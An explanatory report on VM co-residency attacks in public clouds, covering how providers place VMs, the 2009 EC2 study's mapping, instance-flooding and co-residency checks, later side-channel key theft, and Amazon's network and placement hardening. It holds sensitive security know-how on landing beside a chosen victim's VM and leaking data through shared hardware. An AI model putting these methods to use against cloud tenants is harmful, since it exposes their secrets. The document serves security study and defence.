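# VM co-residency attacks on public clouds and how providers hardened placement

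## How a cloud chooses the machine for a VM, and why sharing one is a risk

In a co-residency attack, a public cloud customer tries to get their own VM onto the physical server that runs another customer's VM. Public clouds such as Amazon's EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure often run unrelated customers' VMs on the same server. Sharing a server does not in itself expose one customer's data to another, but both customers use some of the same hardware, and an attacker can sometimes work out a neighbour's secrets from the effects that the neighbour's programs have on it. Since 2009, researchers have studied how an attacker gets onto a target's server, first on EC2 and later on the other large clouds. The same question arises for GPU servers that run AI models for many customers at once.

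### Virtual machines, hosts and tenants

Most cloud customers rent virtual machines (VMs). A VM behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, but it is one of several running on the same physical server, the host. A program on the host, the hypervisor, creates the VMs and keeps them apart. According to the *Traditional virtualization primer* in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, the hypervisor steps in only for certain sensitive operations, such as changing the processor's control registers. For almost everything else, a VM runs its instructions directly on the host's processor. This makes VMs fast, but it also means that VMs on the same host share physical hardware with little separating them.

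A cloud's customers, called tenants, have to treat one another as untrusted, because anyone with a payment card can become one. Providers put several tenants on one host because most VMs need only a small part of it. *Protean* (Hadary, Marshall and colleagues, 2020), which describes the system that places VMs on Azure, reports that VMs with one or two processor cores made up about 55% of the total in one large group of data centres and 79% in another. In the group whose hardware the paper lists, most servers had 24 or 40 cores. A provider that gave every small customer a whole server would leave most of its hardware idle. Hadary and colleagues estimate that, at Azure's size, even a 1% reduction in fragmentation (capacity wasted because VMs fit badly into servers) can save about $100 million a year.

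The hardware that neighbouring VMs share depends on the provider and the kind of VM. On EC2, each VM gets its own processor and memory resources, but all the VMs on a host share the network and the disk subsystem, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance types*. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* adds that two tenants never use the same processor core at the same time, though VMs of some sizes can share parts of the last-level cache, which stores recently used data for many cores.

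A region is a separate geographic area containing several isolated availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. According to AWS's *Regions and Zones*, customers pick the region and can either pick the zone or let Amazon choose one based on system health and free capacity. An Azure zone typically holds 10,000 to 100,000 servers, although the smallest have about a thousand. Cloud providers call a running VM an instance. The instance type is the model of VM, with a fixed amount of processing power, memory and storage, and on EC2 it also determines the host's hardware.

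### How the provider picks a host

A customer who orders a VM specifies its type and approximate location, and the provider's software chooses the host according to a rule called the placement policy. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) treats this task as a version of the classical bin packing problem, in which items of different sizes keep arriving and leaving and must be fitted into bins. Providers rarely publish their policies, but engineers at Microsoft and Google have described theirs in some detail.

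On Azure, one allocation service places VMs across a whole zone, using around a hundred rules. Some of these are absolute. The host must have enough free cores, memory and disk, and a VM that needs a GPU must go to a server that has one. The other rules are preferences, which Azure's engineers rank strictly, so a lower rule only breaks ties left by higher ones. The service begins with clusters, which are groups of about a thousand identical servers. It discards the clusters that cannot run the VM, sorts the rest and keeps the best 8 to 16, which usually contain 10,000 to 15,000 servers in total. It then applies a second set of rules to the individual servers. Finally, it picks at random among the few that match best. The whole process typically takes about 20 milliseconds.

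Azure has competing preferences when it places a VM. To save capacity, it favours servers already in use that the new VM would nearly fill. It also favours clusters with more free room, so that existing customers there can grow, and it avoids servers that look likely to fail. A customer who orders several VMs can require Azure to spread them over different racks, so that one fault does not stop them all.

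Google's scheduler works in a similar order. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how it first finds the hosts with enough room and then scores them, with tight packing among the last considerations, behind other business goals. Google keeps separate pools of hosts for different families of VM, so a customer's choice of family rules out most of the fleet. It also sometimes moves running VMs between hosts, for maintenance or to close gaps, so two VMs that share a host may not stay together.

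To start VMs quickly, a provider may choose the server that last used the same disk image, since a copy may still be on its local disk (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*).

On the ordinary shared service, customers do not name a particular host, but they can influence where their VMs are placed. Varadarajan and colleagues list the inputs a customer controls: the provider, the region or data centre, the instance type, the number of VMs, the launch time and, for those willing to register more than once, the number of accounts. Customers do not control other factors that affect placement, such as how many VMs are already running. A launch strategy is a particular choice of the controllable inputs, for example launching 20 VMs of a certain type ten minutes after the victim's service has expanded.

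Customers can also ask AWS to pack their VMs close together or force them apart, according to *Placement groups for your Amazon EC2 instances*. Without such a request, EC2 tries to spread them across the underlying hardware to protect the customer from hardware failures. This default also helps an attacker, because 20 VMs on 20 different hosts have more neighbours than 20 VMs on one.

Azure chooses a server at random only after its rules have cut a zone down to a few servers, and those rules depend on the VM's type and the state of the servers at that moment. Hadary and colleagues observed that successive requests tend to be for the same type of VM and that few servers change state between one request and the next. Two customers who order the same type within a short time are therefore likely to get much the same shortlist of servers. This is an inference from the design, not something they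 measured, but it fits a pattern that researchers have found from the outside, called placement locality, which is the tendency of a policy to put VMs that start close together in time, or that belong to one account, on the same few hosts.

### Who the attacker is and what the attack involves

Research on these attacks usually assumes an honest provider. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, the first study of the problem on EC2, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) excluded dishonest staff and flaws in the hypervisor. They reasoned that a provider could read its customers' data, but that every form of outsourcing carries this risk. They focused on what the cloud newly allowed an outsider to do. Their attacker is an ordinary customer who rents VMs through the normal interface and has no inside knowledge of the placement policy. Varadarajan and colleagues make the same assumption and allow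 the attacker any number of accounts but only a limited budget.

The assumption has hardly changed since. *Kumo* (2026) is a simulator for studying the security of serverless platforms, which run a customer's code in short-lived containers and decide where to put them. In its threat model, the attacker sends only valid requests and cannot see where the code runs, but repeated requests raise the chance of sharing a server with the victim. Such an attack can therefore look much like normal use, and a provider cannot stop it just by fixing a software bug.

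The attacker first narrows down the victim's region, zone and instance type and, if possible, when the victim's VMs start. Some of this may be public. Many services add VMs automatically when traffic rises, so a burst of requests to the victim's website can also make new victim VMs start when the attacker chooses. The attacker may also run trial launches to learn how the placement policy behaves.

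The attacker then tries to land on the victim's host by launching VMs, using a strategy based on the first stage. If this works, the attacker has achieved co-residency, which means that two tenants' VMs are running on the same host at the same time (many papers call it co-location). The provider does not report co-residency, so the attacker needs a co-residency check, a test of whether two VMs share a host. Without one, an attacker with 20 VMs would not know which to keep, or whether to discard them all and try again.

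The attacker can start to extract information only after this. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) divide attacks on serverless platforms into much the same stages. They remark that most research on side channels deals with extraction and neglects the earlier steps. Yet reaching the right server is difficult, and it becomes harder as data centres grow.

A side channel leaks information about a victim through the victim's effect on a shared resource. AWS gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess that begins correctly takes slightly longer to reject, so an observer who can time the rejections precisely can recover the password character by character. Between two VMs, the leak is often through a shared cache. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and then measures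 how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show that someone else has used that part in the meantime.

A covert channel uses the same physical effects, but both ends cooperate. One VM deliberately loads a shared resource to send a signal, and the other measures the delay. Placement researchers use covert channels mainly as ground truth for whether two VMs share a host. A researcher who controls both VMs can try to send a message between them through, for example, the host's disk, and if the message arrives, the VMs share a host. An attacker normally cannot do this because they do not control the victim's VM, so they have to find another check.

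Researchers have recently extracted secrets from neighbours on commercial clouds. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) carried out a complete cross-tenant attack on a vulnerable implementation of a digital signature scheme running on Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform. *Rain* (2026), by the security research group VUSec, combined a processor flaw known since 2018 with a second weakness that is harmless by itself. The attack took an average of 15 hours to recover a web server's secret key from another VM on a commercial cloud.

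VUSec judged in its disclosure report that the attack put customer data at direct risk on Google Compute Engine, while on AWS it weakened the system without directly endangering customer data. CyberScoop reported that Google had applied new fixes and that Amazon considered customer data on its current platform unaffected, so this route should be closed. But Google's earlier protections against the 2018 flaw had been insufficient, which is a reason to care about whose VMs can share a machine.

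The difficulty of an attack depends on whom the attacker is after. Ristenpart and colleagues distinguish attackers who would settle for any of a number of known services from those who want one particular victim, and they expect the second task to take more time and money. An attacker who would accept any neighbour hardly needs a launch strategy, at least on a cloud that tends to fill servers already in use.

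### The odds under random placement

To judge whether an attacker has gained anything from a launch strategy, one needs to know how often pure luck would do the job. Varadarajan and colleagues supply a yardstick, the reference probability. They imagine a data centre with N hosts that places every VM uniformly at random. The victim has v VMs, each on a different host, and the attacker launches a VMs. One attacker VM lands on a victim's host with probability v/N and misses with probability 1 − v/N. All a of them miss with probability (1 − v/N)^a. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

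1 − (1 − v/N)^a

With 1,000 hosts and a single victim VM, an attacker who launches 20 VMs has about a 2% chance of sharing the victim's host. A 50% chance takes about 693 launches. With 50,000 hosts, 20 launches give about a 0.04% chance, and a 50% chance takes nearly 35,000. The odds improve if the victim runs more VMs or if the attacker will accept any of several victims.

| Hosts (N) | Victim VMs (v) | Chance with 20 attacker VMs | Attacker VMs needed for a 50% chance |
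|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0% | about 693 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 33% | about 35 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.04% | about 34,700 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 0.8% | about 1,730 |

Cost alone would not rule out even the larger numbers of VMs. The cheapest VM that Varadarajan and colleagues found on the three clouds cost $0.026 an hour. At that price, running 693 VMs for an hour cost about $18, and running 34,700 cost about $900. Account limits are a bigger obstacle. In 2009, EC2 allowed 20 running VMs per account by default, so the larger attempt would have needed more than 1,700 accounts, unless the attacker launched the VMs in batches and discarded those that did not land on the target's machine.

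The formula simplifies reality, mostly in the attacker's favour. It assumes every host has unlimited room, but real hosts fill up, and an attacker cannot reach a victim on a full host until another VM leaves. Varadarajan and colleagues also set N at 1,000 for their comparisons, although the smallest reported EC2 data centre had about 50,000 servers. They chose a small N because it overstates the chance of co-residency by luck, which makes that baseline harder to beat. They built their measures of a cloud's weakness on the comparison with this baseline.

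A placement attack tries to put a VM on the victim's host more often than random placement would. The attacker looks for regularities in the placement policy, such as separate pools for each VM family or a preference for the same few hosts over a short period, that narrow the candidate hosts to far fewer than the total. On EC2 in 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues landed on a chosen victim's host about 40% of the time with 20 launches, compared with 2% for random placement over even 1,000 hosts.

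## The 2009 study of Amazon EC2: mapping the network and landing beside a chosen VM

The 40% result came from Thomas Ristenpart, Eran Tromer, Hovav Shacham and Stefan Savage, who worked at the University of California, San Diego and at MIT. They used ordinary paid accounts to survey EC2 and run their longest launch experiment in October and November 2008. EC2 then had one region in the United States, which they studied, and one in Europe, each with three zones. Customers could choose from five types of Linux VM, and the smallest, m1.small, cost $0.10 an hour.

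The paper introduced two terms that are now widely used, according to Krishnaraj (2019) in *Dr. Hovav Shacham Awarded ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award 2019*. "Cloud cartography" means working out a provider's internal layout from the outside. A cloud has a "placement vulnerability" if some launch strategy puts an attacker's VM on a victim's host much more often than simply launching many VMs would.

### Mapping EC2 from its internal addresses

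Every VM on EC2 had an external address for traffic from the internet and an internal address for traffic within Amazon's network. Amazon's name service returned the external address when a VM's public name was looked up from outside EC2, and the internal address when it was looked up from another EC2 VM. Anyone who rented one VM could therefore find the internal address of any public server on EC2.

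Ristenpart and colleagues suspected that Amazon assigned internal addresses from separate ranges for each zone and perhaps for each type of VM. If so, an attacker could tell from a victim's internal address which zone and type to request.

To find out, they launched 20 VMs for each of the 15 combinations of zone and type, 300 in all, from one account. The three zones used separate parts of the address range. They shut these VMs down and, 39 hours later, launched 100 more in one of the zones from a second account. Fifty-five of the new VMs received an address that one of the first account's VMs had held. No address went to VMs of two different types.

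The repeats suggested that an internal address belonged to a particular physical machine and not to a customer. Amazon could have given each new VM any free address, but this would have made routing traffic inside the data centre much harder.

A few hundred VMs could not cover the whole address range, so the researchers pooled their records of 4,499 VMs that they had launched from several accounts during their experiments. These VMs had used 977 different internal addresses. EC2 ran on the Xen hypervisor, and each host had a privileged VM, called Dom0, that managed the customers' VMs and passed on their network traffic. The researchers also recorded the Dom0 addresses.

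They then divided the address range into blocks of 256 addresses that share their first three numbers (a /24 block, in network engineers' notation). By inspecting the data, they arrived at four rules for labelling the blocks:

- All addresses with the same first two numbers are in the same zone.
- A block takes the type of any VM that the researchers have seen in it. If they have seen more than one type there, the block gets several labels.
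- A block with a Dom0 address in it contains only Dom0 addresses, and takes the type of the VMs that those Dom0s manage.
- All the blocks between one Dom0 block and the next take the type of the first Dom0 block.

The last rule let the researchers label blocks where they had never had a VM, because Amazon consistently numbered the Dom0s just before the customer VMs they managed.

The rules assigned a single zone and type to 723 of the 869 blocks in the data, or 83%. Another 23 had one zone but two possible types, and 123 remained unlabeled because the researchers had no samples from those parts of the range.

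The 83% is the share of the map that the researchers could fill in. On the accuracy of its labels, they reported only that they had not yet found a VM that contradicted the map. This was weak evidence because they had derived the rules from their own VMs. A later experiment gave better support. The researchers launched VMs of one type in one zone, and these shared hosts with 141 public servers that the map had assigned to the same zone and type.

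They also needed a list of possible victims. They tried to connect to 57,344 external addresses in the ranges Amazon had registered for EC2, using the two ports that web servers normally use. From inside EC2, they then looked up every server that answered, which gave them 14,054 internal addresses. To stay within Amazon's terms of use, they contacted only these two ports and downloaded no more than 1,024 bytes from any server. For their experiments, they kept the 6,577 servers that returned an ordinary web page.

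An attacker could use the map to choose which of the 15 combinations of zone and VM type to order, but not to identify the victim's host. The choice mattered because a VM of the wrong type or in the wrong zone had almost no chance of landing beside the victim.

### Recognising a shared host

The researchers found three signs that two VMs shared a host. The most useful was a matching Dom0 address. A traceroute lists the machines a message passes through on its way to a destination. On EC2, the first machine on any route out of a VM was the Dom0 of its own host, and the last before the destination was the Dom0 of the destination's host, so an attacker could use a traceroute to compare the two addresses.

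Round trips between VMs on the same host were also faster, and the VMs had consecutive internal addresses. An m1.small host seemed to have room for eight VMs, since it had four processor cores and Amazon limited each VM to half a core. The addresses of any two VMs on such a host therefore differed by at most seven.

Ristenpart and colleagues used a covert channel through the hard disk to confirm that a matching Dom0 address meant a shared host. One VM sent a 1 by reading from random places on the disk, which slowed down other VMs using it, and sent a 0 by doing nothing. The other VM detected these bits by repeatedly timing its own reads from a fixed place on the disk.

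The researchers launched 20 VMs from each of two accounts in the same zone, repeated this twice more, and found 31 pairs with matching Dom0 addresses. For each pair they sent a five-bit message in both directions. Of the 62 messages, 60 arrived intact and the other two each had one wrong bit. In both of those pairs the message in the other direction arrived intact, so all 31 pairs shared a host. Twelve pairs were on hosts that had appeared in an earlier round, so the test covered fewer than 31 machines.

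During the same test they timed messages to the co-resident VM and to two control VMs in each zone:

| Destination | Median round trip (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| VM on the same host | 0.242 |
| Control VMs in the same zone | 0.436 and 0.550 |
| Control VMs in Zone 1 | 1.027 and 1.164 |
| Control VMs in Zone 2 | 1.113 and 1.187 |

A VM on the same host answered almost twice as fast as the nearest control. The paper reports only medians, so it is hard to tell how often a single timing would have misled an attacker. The researchers relied on the Dom0 address from then on.

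The researchers sent messages only between VMs whose Dom0 addresses matched. The test therefore shows that a match reliably indicated a shared host, but not that the address check found every shared host. If it missed any, the success rates they reported later were too low.

An attacker could first compare the two VMs' internal addresses and run a traceroute to the victim only if the addresses were close. If the traceroute showed a single machine between the two VMs, that machine was their shared Dom0. The check sent the victim at most two packets, so it was very unlikely to attract attention.

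### Launching VMs at random times

While mapping EC2, the researchers noticed several patterns in how it placed VMs. EC2 never ran two VMs from the same account on one host, so an account that launched 20 VMs together always got 20 different hosts. EC2 also showed two forms of placement locality. With sequential locality, a customer who shut down a VM and started another often got the same host back. With parallel locality, VMs that two customers launched at about the same time often ended up on the same host.

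Sequential locality hinders an attacker who launches VMs repeatedly, as the first launch strategy showed. In this brute-force strategy, the attacker picks a large set of targets and keeps launching VMs of the right type in the right zone. Each VM checks whether it shares a host with any target, and the attacker shuts it down if it does not.

Ristenpart and colleagues used the map to pick out the 1,686 public web servers that appeared to be m1.small VMs in Zone 3. Over 18 days they launched 1,785 probe VMs there, which shared a host with 141 of the web servers, or 8.4%. If each probe had run for one billed hour, the experiment would have cost about $180.

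The 1,785 probes landed on 78 hosts. Random placement over 1,000 hosts would have spread them over about 830. The first 510 probes found 90% of the 141 targets, and the remaining 1,275 found only about 14 more.

The 8.4% is a lower bound because the researchers counted a target only if it was still serving web pages at the address they had recorded, and some of the servers had probably moved or shut down since the survey. Still, an attacker who wanted one particular server would have had poor odds with this strategy, and launching more VMs would have helped little.

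### Launching VMs soon after the victim

The second strategy exploits parallel locality. The attacker waits until the victim starts a new VM, then launches as many VMs of the same type as possible in the same zone. The researchers called this instance flooding. To time it, an attacker could provoke the victim's service into expanding, or watch a server until it disappeared and came back as a new VM.

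For these experiments the researchers mostly used VMs from their own accounts as victims. They first launched 1, 10 or 20 victims in each zone and, at least five minutes later, about 20 probes from another account:

| Zone | 1 victim | 10 victims | 20 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 | 1 reached | 5 reached | 7 reached |
| Zone 2 | 0 reached | 3 reached | 8 reached |
| Zone 3 | 1 reached | 2 reached | 8 reached |

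Taken together, the probes reached 35 of 93 victims, or 38%, and the choice of zone made no clear difference.

The 40% figure comes from a second experiment in Zone 1. In each of 30 trials, the researchers launched one new victim and followed it within five minutes with 20 probes. They ran ten trials around midday, ten in the afternoon and ten at night, and four of each ten succeeded. Running 20 probes for an hour cost $2.

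With only thirty trials in one zone, the true rate could statistically have been anywhere from about 25% to 58%. It also seems to have varied with conditions on EC2. In another experiment, which studied how full the hosts were, the researchers ran ten rounds, launching 20 victims and then 20 probes in each. The probes reached 149 of the 200 victims, or about 75%, with between 8 and 18 reached per round. The researchers do not explain why this rate was so much higher.

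An attacker did not have to launch probes soon after the victim started. In a further test, the researchers started 40 victims, which landed on 36 hosts, and left them running for about two days. Every hour they launched 20 probes, checked whether any shared a host with a victim, and shut the probes down. The success rate stayed about the same throughout, though there are no results for hours 34 to 43 because the researchers' scripts failed.

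By the end, the probes had reached 24 of the 36 hosts. If each round had independently had a 40% chance of reaching each host, 20 rounds would almost certainly have reached all 36. Instead, the hourly probes kept returning to much the same machines, as expected from sequential locality, and the number of new hosts they found fell quickly. An attacker who missed a victim in the first few rounds was therefore less likely to succeed by repeating the same launch.

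The steady success rate also raises a doubt about parallel locality. If VMs landed together because they launched at about the same time, the rate should have dropped as the hours passed. EC2 may have been steadily filling a fairly small group of hosts, and both the victims and the probes landed there because those hosts had room. In that case, timing mattered less than the researchers first thought, at least over two days.

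### How much better this was than chance

The attack had about a 40% chance of success, roughly 20 times the 2% reference probability for 1,000 hosts. By the same formula, random placement would give a 40% chance with only about 40 hosts, so locality had in effect reduced the search to that many machines.

Part of the advantage came from the map, which confined the search to one zone and one type of VM. The brute-force results allow a rough estimate of how much this helped. The probes found 141 targets on 78 hosts, or about 1.8 per host. If that was typical, the 1,686 targets were spread over about 930 hosts, and 20 randomly placed VMs would have had about a 2% chance of landing beside any given target.

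The pool was probably smaller than this, since the probes missed servers that had moved and tended to land on emptier hosts. But even with 300 hosts, random placement would have succeeded only about 6% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from locality, and the attacker used the map mainly to decide where to exploit it.

EC2 as a whole was much larger. In Cloudscaling's *Amazon's EC2 Generating 220M Annually*, cloud consultant Randy Bias relied on two unnamed sources to put it at about 40,000 servers in 2009. Spread evenly over six zones, that would be about 6,700 servers per zone. If an attacker knew only the victim's zone and launched 20 VMs that landed there at random, the chance of one sharing a server with the victim would have been 0.3%.

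### Other companies' servers, and why some attempts failed

The researchers also tried the strategy on VMs that belonged to other companies. RightScale, which helped businesses run services on EC2, offered a free demonstration that started a new VM under RightScale's own account. The researchers signed up, found the VM on their map and launched many probes in the same area. The first time, a probe from the second round of 20 landed on the VM's host. Another time, they used two accounts and launched 38 probes per round. In the second round, a probe from each account landed on the RightScale VM's host, so three customers' VMs were running on the same machine.

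The researchers also tried rPath, which offered similar demonstrations. They landed beside one of its VMs with 40 probes, but a second attempt failed even after several rounds.

These attempts were too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the strategy also worked on VMs the researchers had not launched from their own accounts, and that it took about as much effort as expected from the controlled experiments.

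Ristenpart and colleagues believed that the rPath attempts had failed because the victim was on a full host, which for m1.small seemed to mean eight VMs. Nearly full hosts also seemed harder to reach, because EC2 slightly favoured emptier machines. In the experiment with 200 victims, they counted the public web servers already running beside each victim. Victims that the probes reached had 1.2 such neighbours on average, while victims that the probes missed had 1.7.

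This count was crude because it left out every VM that did not run a public web server. The researchers expected a better method to show a stronger effect, but they avoided more intrusive scans that might have broken Amazon's rules. A customer could not easily have defended itself by filling a host with its own VMs, because EC2 never put two VMs from one account on the same host. Filling a host would have taken eight accounts and some luck.

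### What an attacker could learn after landing

The researchers next looked at what a VM could learn about its neighbours by filling the processor's cache with data and timing how long that data took to read back. Between filling the cache and timing the read, their VM ran in a loop until the hypervisor paused it to let another VM run, so the timing reflected how busy the other VMs had been.

They first used this to check for co-residency without relying on the network, so Amazon could not disable the check by rearranging its network. They took 100 measurements while the victim's web server was idle and another 100 while a third computer sent it a heavy stream of requests. The requests clearly raised the measurements in two pairs of VMs on shared hosts and made no difference in a pair on separate hosts. Each set of 100 took about 12 seconds, so the check was slower than comparing Dom0 addresses.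 It also worked only on a victim whose workload the attacker could influence or already knew.

The researchers could also use these measurements to roughly estimate a website's traffic. They sent a co-resident server 0, 50, 100 or 200 requests a minute and found that the average reading time rose with the rate. They requested a 3-megabyte file, which made the effect easier to detect because it loaded the server more heavily than an ordinary page would. An attacker might use this method to learn how busy a competitor's site was, though the experiment tested only four widely spaced rates on a single pair of VMs.

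The researchers ran both of these tests on EC2, but they tried a more ambitious attack only on their own hardware. This attack measured the timing of a person's keystrokes, which earlier research had shown can help recover a typed password. On an otherwise idle machine, the attacking VM detected 95% of the keystrokes and timed them to within about 13 milliseconds. It also registered 0.3 false keystrokes per second.

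The method would have been harder to use on EC2, because it works only when both VMs are taking turns on the same processor core, and EC2 moved VMs between four cores. The researchers estimated that an attacker and a victim would share a core about a quarter of the time, and other customers' VMs would add noise.

The researchers did not extract an encryption key. The paper lists several obstacles, including VMs moving between cores and the unknown activity of other VMs. In MIT Technology Review's *Vulnerability Seen in Amazon's Cloud-Computing* (2009), Tromer said that they had not demonstrated key theft "in this context yet", although he believed the side channels could make it possible.

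Later work supported him. Threatpost's *Side-Channel Attack Steals Crypto Key from Co-Located Virtual Machines* reported that a team including Ristenpart had recovered a key from a neighbouring VM in a laboratory set up to resemble EC2. In October 2015, Worcester Polytechnic Institute announced that its researchers were the first to obtain keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, from a VM in Amazon's public cloud (WPI, 2015). In 2009, then, techniques for placing a VM beside a target were well ahead of techniques for extracting information from it.

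### Amazon's reply

Amazon responded on 17 September 2009, about two months before the researchers presented their paper. In *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (2009), AWS accepted that the mapping techniques could raise an attacker's chance of landing beside a chosen VM, and promised safeguards against them. It called the side-channel attacks hypothetical and said they were based on tests in a "carefully controlled lab environment" that did not match EC2.

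By 23 October, Amazon spokeswoman Kay Kinton had said that the safeguards were in place but, for security reasons, would not describe them, according to MIT Technology Review. She also told Computerworld, in a report carried by IT World Canada, that it was still unclear how an attacker would use a position on the victim's server.

Amazon's description of the side-channel work was only partly accurate. It fit the keystroke experiment, which the researchers had run on their own machine under favourable conditions, but not the load and traffic measurements, which they had made between live VMs on EC2. Ristenpart's lecture slides, *Cloud security*, also label both measurements as EC2 experiments. Amazon's claim that a serious attack would be much harder in practice was better supported, since nobody had yet stolen a secret from another customer this way.

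In its reply, Amazon promised only to address the mapping and did not mention the placement policy, although locality accounted for most of the attacker's advantage. Without a map, an attacker could have guessed that the victim was using m1.small, the most popular type, and flooded all three zones with 60 VMs for about $6. If Amazon also hid the Dom0 addresses, the attacker could use the slower cache-based check. The safeguards would therefore have made the attack more laborious without stopping it.

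The researchers had made much the same point in their paper. They expected that hiding the network's layout would only slow a determined attacker, and they recommended that Amazon let customers pay for machines they shared with nobody else.

Amazon published no details, so it is hard to judge what it had changed by October 2009. Some years later, Xu, Wang and Wu found in *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud* that Dom0 no longer appeared in traceroutes and that addresses revealed less about a VM's zone and type. But for VMs outside Amazon's newer private networks, a lookup from inside EC2 still turned a public name into an internal address, as it had in 2008.

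## Private networks and address changes: what ended network-based mapping

The 2008 attack on EC2 used the network to choose which VMs to order and to confirm that two VMs shared a host. It could do this because all of EC2's customers were on one internal network. Amazon began to offer private networks in 2009 and shut down the last VM on the shared network in 2023. Throughout that time, it kept putting different customers' VMs on the same hosts.

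### From one shared network to many private ones

All Things Distributed's *Farewell EC2-Classic, it’s been swell* (2023) describes EC2's original network, later known as EC2-Classic, as a single flat network that used the roughly 16.8 million addresses beginning with 10. No two running VMs could have the same address, so at any given time an internal address identified the same VM for every customer.

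In a virtual private cloud (VPC), each customer has a separate network and chooses its range of internal addresses. Different customers can choose the same range, so the same internal address can exist in many VPCs at once, and an outsider can't use it to learn anything about the host.

Amazon announced VPC as a limited beta on 26 August 2009 (AWS, *Introducing Amazon Virtual Private Cloud*, 2009) and opened it to all EC2 accounts on 14 December (AWS, *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud Enters Unlimited Beta*, 2009). Amazon's reply to Ristenpart and colleagues came three weeks after the first announcement and did not mention VPC. Amazon presented VPC as a way for companies to extend their own networks into the cloud.

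VPC cannot have been the safeguard Amazon said was in place by October 2009, at least for the public web servers the researchers had mapped. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC)*, the beta covered only one zone, and VMs in a VPC had no internet-facing addresses. All their internet traffic went through an encrypted connection to the customer's own network.

In 2011 Amazon added direct internet access and public addresses to VPCs, which let customers move public servers into them, as AWS's *A New Approach to Amazon EC2 Networking* explains. In 2013 Amazon made VPC the default, but only for new customers and for existing customers starting in a region they had not used, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update*. Everyone else stayed on the shared network unless they chose to move.

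AWS accounts opened after 4 December 2013 could use only VPCs, unless Amazon's support staff granted an exception. In *EC2-Classic Networking is Retiring* (2021), Amazon asked the remaining customers to leave EC2-Classic by 15 August 2022. It shut down the last VM on the old network a year after that date.

### How the network signals disappeared

The most important change was to name lookups. According to AWS, when a VM in a VPC looks up the public name of a VM outside that VPC, it receives the other VM's public address. An attacker can still find public servers this way, but can no longer use the results to locate them on a map of the provider's internal network.

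Addresses on the old network also became less regular. Ristenpart and colleagues had suggested that Amazon could assign internal addresses at random when VMs started. Xu and colleagues later found that addresses changed hands often and that some small VMs had addresses previously used by micro VMs, a cheaper type. Nobody had seen this reuse between types in 2008.

Xu and colleagues also found five co-resident pairs of different VM types, so some hosts now ran more than one type. Internal addresses still gave a rough idea of location, since most co-resident pairs were in the same block of 32 addresses, but in 2008 such pairs had been at most seven addresses apart.

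Even without the Dom0's address, an attacker could for a while use traceroute to count the steps, or hops, on the route between two VMs. LaCurts and colleagues reported in May 2013 that the route had one hop if the VMs shared a host and two if they were on different hosts in the same rack. This suggests that traceroute could still identify a shared host more than three years after Amazon announced its safeguards.

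Xu and colleagues found that a one-hop path no longer showed that two VMs shared a host. One m1.small VM had more than 60 neighbours a single hop away, far too many for one host. The researchers tested several such pairs with a covert channel, and most were on different hosts. Amazon seemed to have hidden some of the switches that connect the servers in a rack.

About 76% of the traced routes had at least one unidentified hop. This figure may overstate how much Amazon deliberately hid, because some ordinary network equipment also does not answer traceroutes.

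Amazon hid racks less thoroughly than hosts. A customer could often still see the switch of their own VM's rack, and Xu and colleagues used this to identify 109 racks. Knowing the rack could help an attacker who wanted to overload its power supply, but most side-channel attacks require the attacker's VM to share a host with the victim's.

The last of the network checks was round-trip time, which had worked in 2008 because a host could pass messages directly between its VMs. Varadarajan and colleagues repeated the test in 2015, using a covert channel to establish which VMs shared a host. The times for co-resident pairs overlapped so much with those for other pairs that the researchers could not tell the two groups apart.

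They attributed this to VPCs. Tenants in different VPCs have to use public addresses to reach each other, and this traffic seemed to go out through the data centre's network even when both VMs were on the same host.

The result was the same on Google Compute Engine and Azure, which Varadarajan and colleagues tested alongside EC2. According to Xu and colleagues, Azure also blocked network probing, and its public names did not follow a pattern that an attacker could generate automatically. They thought the ban on probing went too far because customers use traceroutes to diagnose their own faults, and suggested that providers hide only the hops next to the VMs at each end.

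Network clues remained on some services that run customers' applications in containers instead of VMs. On Heroku, for example, Varadarajan and colleagues found that applications on the same host often shared a public address. To check for co-residency this way, however, an attacker needed access to the victim's application or a flaw that made it connect outwards.

### A second survey of EC2

By 2015, private networks had protected new customers for some time, but much of EC2 was still on the old network. In a study presented that August, Xu and colleagues investigated how exposed the VMs on the old network were and whether Amazon had also changed its placement policy.

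They scanned the US-East region in northern Virginia, EC2's largest, for 15 days. Every 20 minutes, a computer outside EC2 pinged every address in Amazon's published ranges and tried 14 ports on each. A second computer, inside EC2, then looked up the name of every VM that had answered. If the lookup returned only a public address, the VM was in a VPC.

On average, about 116,000 VMs, or 17% of those that answered, were in VPCs. Six years after the first study, an attacker could still use the same method to look up the internal addresses of the other 83%, more than half a million VMs in the region, although the addresses were less informative than before.

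The researchers then measured how hard it was to share a host. They launched more than 6,000 VMs, most of them micro, small or medium. In one experiment, two accounts each launched 20 VMs at a time until a VM from one account shared a host with a VM from the other. This took 200 to 300 launches in total. In 2008, a single round with 20 VMs on each side had produced seven or eight pairs that shared a host. In 2012, the same three researchers had needed 160 launches to get one pair.

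Sharing a host with a chosen target took more effort. The researchers launched one victim VM and then sent rounds of 20 probes from another account. They repeated this 15 times for each of four types of VM and needed an average of 300 to 400 probes. The average cost was less than about $50 for every type, and the search usually took no more than two or three hours. They never reached two of their targets, even with more than 1,000 probes launched on two different days.

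At the 2008 success rate of 40% per round of 20 probes, an attacker would have needed about 50 probes on average, costing $5, if rounds were independent. The attack had therefore become perhaps six to eight times harder, but it was still cheap.

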